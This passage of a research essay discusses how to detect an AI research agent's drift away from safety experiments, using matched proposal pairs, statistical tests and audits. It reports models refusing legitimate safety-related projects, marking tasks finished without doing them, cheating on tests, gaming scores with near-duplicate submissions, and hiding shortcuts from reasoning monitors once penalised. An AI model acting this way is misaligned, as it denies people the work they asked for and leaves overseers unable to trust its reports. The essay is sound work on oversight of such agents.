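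Bowkis and colleagues cite two results as evidence that current models already make such errors. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time in tests with impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples. These results show that models can produce misleading work. But researchers caught these cases, so the results don't show how many errors go unnoticed or whether people would miss fewer errors in research done by humans.

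The last step of the argument is that a company may release a dangerous model before later experiments correct the error. The release is catastrophic only if the model does irreversible harm before anyone notices the mistake. Releasing models gradually, with small differences in ability between them, would give people more chances to notice it. Gradual release would help less against a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious harm. The argument gives reason to take undetected error seriously, but it doesn't establish how likely it is.

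Drift in an agent's choice of experiments could make a safety assessment too optimistic even if every study behind it is correct, because nobody would have run the experiment that contradicts it. A reviewer can find a mistake in an experiment that somebody ran, but an experiment that the agent ranked too low leaves no result to check.

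## Which checks would reveal such a drift?

The simplest check would be to offer an agent pairs of equally good proposals, one for safety research and one for capabilities research, and count how often it picks each kind. No published study appears to have measured this preference directly, but most of the methods researchers have used to measure other preferences would work for research proposals.

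Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they picked. The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect means a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. Avoiding unwelcome answers could matter for safety research, since a company may not welcome the news that its model deceives people. But the tasks were website questions, short exercises and professional work, so the link to research proposals is a guess. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports that one model strongly avoided "safety-adjacent" topics, but a safety-adjacent task isn't necessarily AI safety research.

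A preference can also affect a model's advice without affecting the accuracy of its work. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) tested five models that had consistent preferences. According to UK AISI's summary, all five gave donation advice that matched their preferences. On other tasks, two models were slightly more accurate when working for entities they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no difference. Ranking experiments is more like giving advice than answering test questions, so a company that checks only the quality of its agent's work could miss a preference that affects the agent's shortlists.

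### Proposals that differ only in their purpose

Two real proposals differ in more than their purpose. A safety experiment may be ranked lower because it costs more or because its description is vague. A matched pair removes these differences by proposing the same experiment twice, with the same method, data and cost, and changing only the reason for doing it. For example, both proposals could remove near-duplicate texts from the training data, one to speed up learning and the other to make the model less likely to repeat private text word for word.

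An agent that saw both versions side by side might well guess that it was in a test. It's better to compare each version with the same rival proposal in separate conversations. Let $b$ be the number of experiments whose capabilities version beats the rival while the safety version loses, and let $c$ be the number with the opposite result. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired data, uses

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

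Experiments whose two versions both win or both lose don't affect $\chi^2$. Suppose the agent judges 1,000 experiments this way, with $b = 90$ and $c = 60$, so the capabilities versions win only three percentage points more often. Then $\chi^2$ is $900/150 = 6$, and an unbiased agent would produce a value that high about one time in 70.

This test follows from the statistics. No one has published a use of it on research proposals, but in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used it on seven models that made decisions about job candidates, loans and university admissions. They changed one attribute of an application at a time and tested each change on 766 to 2,500 applications. Most of the significant hiring biases were between three and five percentage points. A second model discarded changes that altered anything besides the intended attribute. A company would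 need the same safeguard, because rewriting an experiment's stated purpose can easily make the experiment sound harder or more original.

*Social Priors* (2026) comes closer to the design needed here. Its tasks appear in several versions that differ only in who benefits, such as a user who needs the result or nobody, and the models saw every pair in both orders. Order can affect the choice. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a research system called Agent Laboratory had to choose among 20 benchmarks, and its choice depended strongly on their position in the list but not on their difficulty.

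A preference on matched pairs isn't necessarily a bias. Removing duplicates may be a better way to speed up learning than to protect private text, in which case the agent is right to favour the first version. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) deals with a similar problem in salary predictions, using 495 pairs of similar jobs, one in AI and one outside it, with the titles swapped. Eleven models predicted salaries about 10% higher when a job had the AI title. Real salaries were 2.7% higher for the AI jobs, so only part of the predicted increase was justified.

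Research proposals have no official record of their value. A company could ask researchers to rate both versions of each proposal, or track only how the agent's preference changes over time. If the agent favoured the learning version 50% of the time in spring and 60% in autumn, and the experiments were the same, they can't explain the change. The company would still have to rule out a change in its own priorities or in what researchers know.

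### How many pairs are enough?

A small shift is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose an agent without a preference picks the capabilities proposal in 50% of pairs, and a drifting agent picks it in 55%. The usual standard is 80% power, which means that a test has an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it's real, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it isn't. The number of pairs needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.55 - 0.50}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

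Detecting a shift to 60% takes about 195 pairs, and detecting a shift to 52% takes about 4,900. The benchmark by Baig and colleagues has 92 pairs, enough for a company to detect a shift of about 15 points or more with 80% power.

The half-standard-deviation bias against safety proposals in the earlier long-list example would lead an agent to prefer the capabilities proposal in about 64% of random pairs. A test with 92 pairs would detect that bias about three-quarters of the time. A smaller bias, which leads the agent to prefer the capabilities proposal in 55% of pairs, also matters. If the merit of safety and capabilities proposals follows the same bell curve and the company runs only the top 2% of its list, the smaller bias reduces safety's share of the experiments run from half to about 39%.

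The pairs also have to be independent. Asking the agent about one pair ten times measures its consistency but adds little information about its general preferences. Baig and colleagues' 92 pairs come from only 50 proposals, so they provide less information about those preferences than 92 independent pairs would.

Asking models to choose between two descriptions is affordable because it requires no experiment. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues spent only about $800 running 20 models through all their tests. Writing and checking 780 good proposals would probably cost far more.

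### Running some of the rejected experiments

Matched pairs show whether the stated purpose affects a choice, but they can't show whether the company lost anything because of the agent's real choices. To find out, somebody has to run experiments that the agent rejected. Kanke did this most thoroughly, by attempting every proposal. A company without the resources to do that can run a random sample of the rejected experiments and use it to estimate the results of the rest.

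Suppose an agent proposes 100 experiments and picks 20, and the company runs those 20 along with 8 chosen at random from the other 80. Each of the 8 then stands for 10 rejected experiments. In this invented example, the list contains 45 safety proposals and 55 capabilities proposals, and the company samples four rejected experiments of each kind:

| | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 45 | 55 |
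| Picked by the agent | 5 | 15 |
| Worthwhile among those picked | 4 | 8 |
| Rejected | 40 | 40 |
| Rejected experiments in the sample | 4 | 4 |
| Worthwhile in the sample | 2 | 0 |
| Estimated worthwhile among all rejected | 20 | 0 |

From the audit, the company can estimate that the list contained about 32 worthwhile experiments, 24 in safety and 8 in capabilities. The agent seems to have picked 4 of the worthwhile safety experiments and all 8 of the worthwhile capabilities ones. Without the audit, the company would know only that 12 of its 20 experiments were worthwhile.

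That result rests on two experiments, so although it looks alarming, one audit of this size can't establish a drift. The 95% interval for the number of worthwhile experiments among the 80 rejected ones is about 3 to 50. Even if the rejected safety experiments were just as likely to be worthwhile as the others, both worthwhile experiments in the sample would be safety experiments about one time in five.

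The totals can also mislead if the safety proposals on this list happened to be unusually good, because an agent with mediocre but unbiased judgment would then reject more good safety experiments than good capabilities ones. A fairer comparison uses proposals that the agent rated the same. Suppose it scores every proposal out of 10, and the company looks at those that got a 6. If the agent treats both kinds alike, the safety and capabilities experiments in this group should turn out worthwhile equally often. If half of the safety experiments are worthwhile and only 30% of the capabilities experiments are, the agent is rating safety too low.

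Detecting a difference that large with 80% power takes about 93 experiments of each kind. At eight experiments per list, that means at least 24 lists. A large company could collect these results within months, but it would have to plan the audit from the start because old proposals may no longer be runnable.

Three mistakes could easily ruin the audit: letting the agent pick the sample, telling the people who judge the results which experiments the agent rejected, and using a definition of "worthwhile" that doesn't work for both kinds of experiment. A half-point gain in a score is easy to recognise, but a test that finds no deception may be either useful reassurance or a waste of time. If the judges favour results with clear numbers, as the agent might, the audit will miss the drift.

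An audit also can't cover experiments that the agent never proposed. To check for these gaps, the company could add safety proposals from its own researchers to the list, in the same format as the others, and see how the agent ranks them.

### The same choices for every new version

The clearest evidence of drift would come from giving every new version of a model the same set of choices. The company should keep the set unpublished to avoid contamination and keep the instructions the same. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had an agent choose its own research questions over 13 trial runs. When Fujimura changed the one or two sentences that set the research area, the questions changed a lot. A company that rewrote its instructions between versions couldn't tell whether the model or the wording had caused a shift in the choices.

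Using the same pairs for both versions makes the comparison more sensitive. With a new set of pairs for each version, a company would need about 1,565 pairs per version to detect a change from 50% to 55%, because both percentages would be uncertain. With a fixed set, only the pairs on which the two versions disagree matter. If the new version chooses differently on 15% of the pairs, 10% towards capabilities and 5% towards safety, about 470 pairs are enough.

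An overall score can hide the shift. Suppose the set has 200 pairs in which the safety experiment is better and 200 in which the capabilities experiment is better. Let $a_S$ and $a_C$ be the shares of right choices in the two groups. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{a_S + a_C}{2}, \qquad \text{share of picks for capabilities} = \frac{1 + a_C - a_S}{2}$$

| | Right when safety is better ($a_S$) | Right when capabilities is better ($a_C$) | Accuracy | Picks for capabilities |
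|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 70% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| New version | 66% | 90% | 78% | 62% |

The company would see an improvement of eight points and might well give the new version more freedom to choose. Yet the new version picks capabilities experiments in 62% of pairs, although they are the better choice in only half. Separate scores for the two groups aren't quite enough to reveal this either, because the fall from 70% to 66% is within the margin of error. The company should also calculate the share of picks that go to capabilities, which changed by about four standard errors. That share can shift even when both scores improve. If $a_S$ rose to 75% and $a_C$ to 93%, the new version would still favour capabilities.

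Something similar happened in *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how well models apply human rights to people's actual lives. The capability score rose by 0.71 points from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 while the score for avoiding harm fell by 0.09, so an average of the two would have risen and hidden the decline.

A company also cannot simply subtract the effect that general ability usually has on safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared general ability and safety within six organisations. On one measure of misaligned behaviour, the rank correlation ranged from +0.71 among Anthropic's models to −1.00 among Mistral's. These figures are very rough, because each organisation had only four to eight models, and they provide no standard correction.

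Anthropic has compared task preferences across its models, although not to look for this kind of drift. *Task Preferences*, which summarizes the company's results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes pairwise choices over 3,600 synthetic tasks. Mythos Preview was the first model with a statistically significant preference for tasks that require more agency, meaning complex tasks with room for autonomous exploration, so such comparisons can detect a new preference. They also seem repeatable. In the task-preference study that found one model avoiding safety-adjacent topics, three repeat runs correlated at 0.94 with the original.

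### Changing the purpose of a simulated project

In the simulated research jobs described earlier, Souly and colleagues varied whether the research was related to safety, but they tested how models carry out a project, not which project they choose. They built each scenario from four factors: the goal of the research, the activity, whether the project would change the assistant itself or another model, and whether the assistant worked alone or with a user. The activities included creating training data, summarising experiments and choosing monitors for a model's traffic. One set of scenarios had goals related to safety, and another had ordinary goals, such as better maths or better software tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and made up the output of the assistant's commands.

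The four assistants were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Human reviewers found no sabotage by any of them. Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 refused the safety-related projects much more often than the ordinary ones. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused far less often, whatever the project's goal. Overall, refusals did not depend on whether the project would change the assistant itself.

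This doesn't show that the two models dislike safety research in general, because Souly and colleagues chose the safety goals to provoke unusual behaviour, based on earlier conversations with Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5. Many of the goals were controversial, such as changing a model's values or making it less likely to report wrongdoing. Matched pairs would need less controversial purposes, such as detecting deception.

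The ordinary projects weren't a clean comparison either, since the simulation sometimes gave them a more troubling purpose. For example, it turned a maths project into one on teaching models to solve pupils' homework instead of explaining it. When Souly and colleagues stopped telling the model that ran the simulation to look for misbehaviour, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, but the early Opus 4.5 refused slightly more.

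Refusals also happened in real work. While preparing the study, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to help format scenario descriptions, and it declined because the research was about deception. In the simulations without a user, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often marked a task as finished without attempting it. They sometimes did the work after two or three reminders. A company that counted only tasks marked as finished could mistake such refusals for completed research.

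Souly and colleagues checked whether the models could recognise the test. They took records of real coding sessions at AISI, recreated the same kinds of task in their simulation, and asked each model which of two records came from a test. The models were close to chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But they could usually pick out the safety scenarios as tests, often on the grounds that the situation was unusually sensitive and the stakes were high.

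A test of the agent's choices may have less of this problem. A research agent ranks proposals as part of its normal work, and a list that includes a few matched proposals needn't look unusual. Nobody has tested whether models would notice the matched proposals.

### Why reading the record isn't enough

A company could also look for signs of a preference in what its agents write. This is worth doing, but it will miss many cases, partly because there is so much to read. In August 2026, Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, described three of its automated projects. In each one, a group of about four to six Claude agents worked on a safety problem, usually for about 16 hours. A typical run produced a couple of hundred submissions, each with a hypothesis and a result.

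In the first project, the agents had to teach a model some artificial concepts without making it less coherent. The scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The Arcadia team then duplicated the agents' conversations at various points and asked the duplicates what they were working on. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another had submitted more than ten near-identical versions, hoping one would score higher by chance.

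In the second project, the agents' first methods got the highest possible score. The agents then made up harder tests and produced what the team considered its best results, but their descriptions became increasingly hard to follow. One agent wrote in a submission's title that it would complete the "keying x meta 2x2", which means nothing to a reader who hasn't followed the run. A researcher looking for drift would have to judge hundreds of choices described this way.

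The third project was meant to produce evidence on whether Claude's opinions influence AI safety researchers. The agents mostly resubmitted the same text, and the researcher dismissed the repeat run as a failure. But by asking questions, the team learned that one agent had started collecting real data after a restart, then gone back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place. People had seen roughly what they expected to see, as they had in the first project, and the researcher had missed good work this time rather than bad.

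Asking the agents directly helped, but their answers aren't dependable evidence. The team acknowledges that a model could lie. A reader pointed out that asking an agent whether it would behave differently without competition could itself change the answer, and suggested comparing the answers with what the agents had submitted. Another reader suggested having agents write instructions for a separate agent to carry out, since instructions clear enough for that agent should also be clear to a person. This approach, which TasteVal uses, would make the chosen experiments easier to understand but wouldn't explain why an agent rejected the others.

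Even a clear explanation may leave out the real reason for a decision. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a bias only if the model rarely cited the attribute behind it as a reason. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 saw two versions of a loan application with identical finances and different religious affiliations. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation mentioned religion, and each would have seemed reasonable alone. Only comparing many such pairs revealed the pattern, a difference of 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 applications. An agent could similarly call the same experiment "too noisy" when the aim is safety and "worth a try" when the aim is faster learning.

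Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain why Google avoids penalising suspicious remarks in a model's reasoning during training. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If shortcuts themselves also became 26% more common, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

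The run was small, and Google didn't release the model. But in a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. The same could happen with an agent's reasons for rejecting experiments. If a company penalised every remark that showed reluctance to do safety research, the remarks might disappear while the rankings stayed the same, and the company would lose one of the easier ways to notice the problem.
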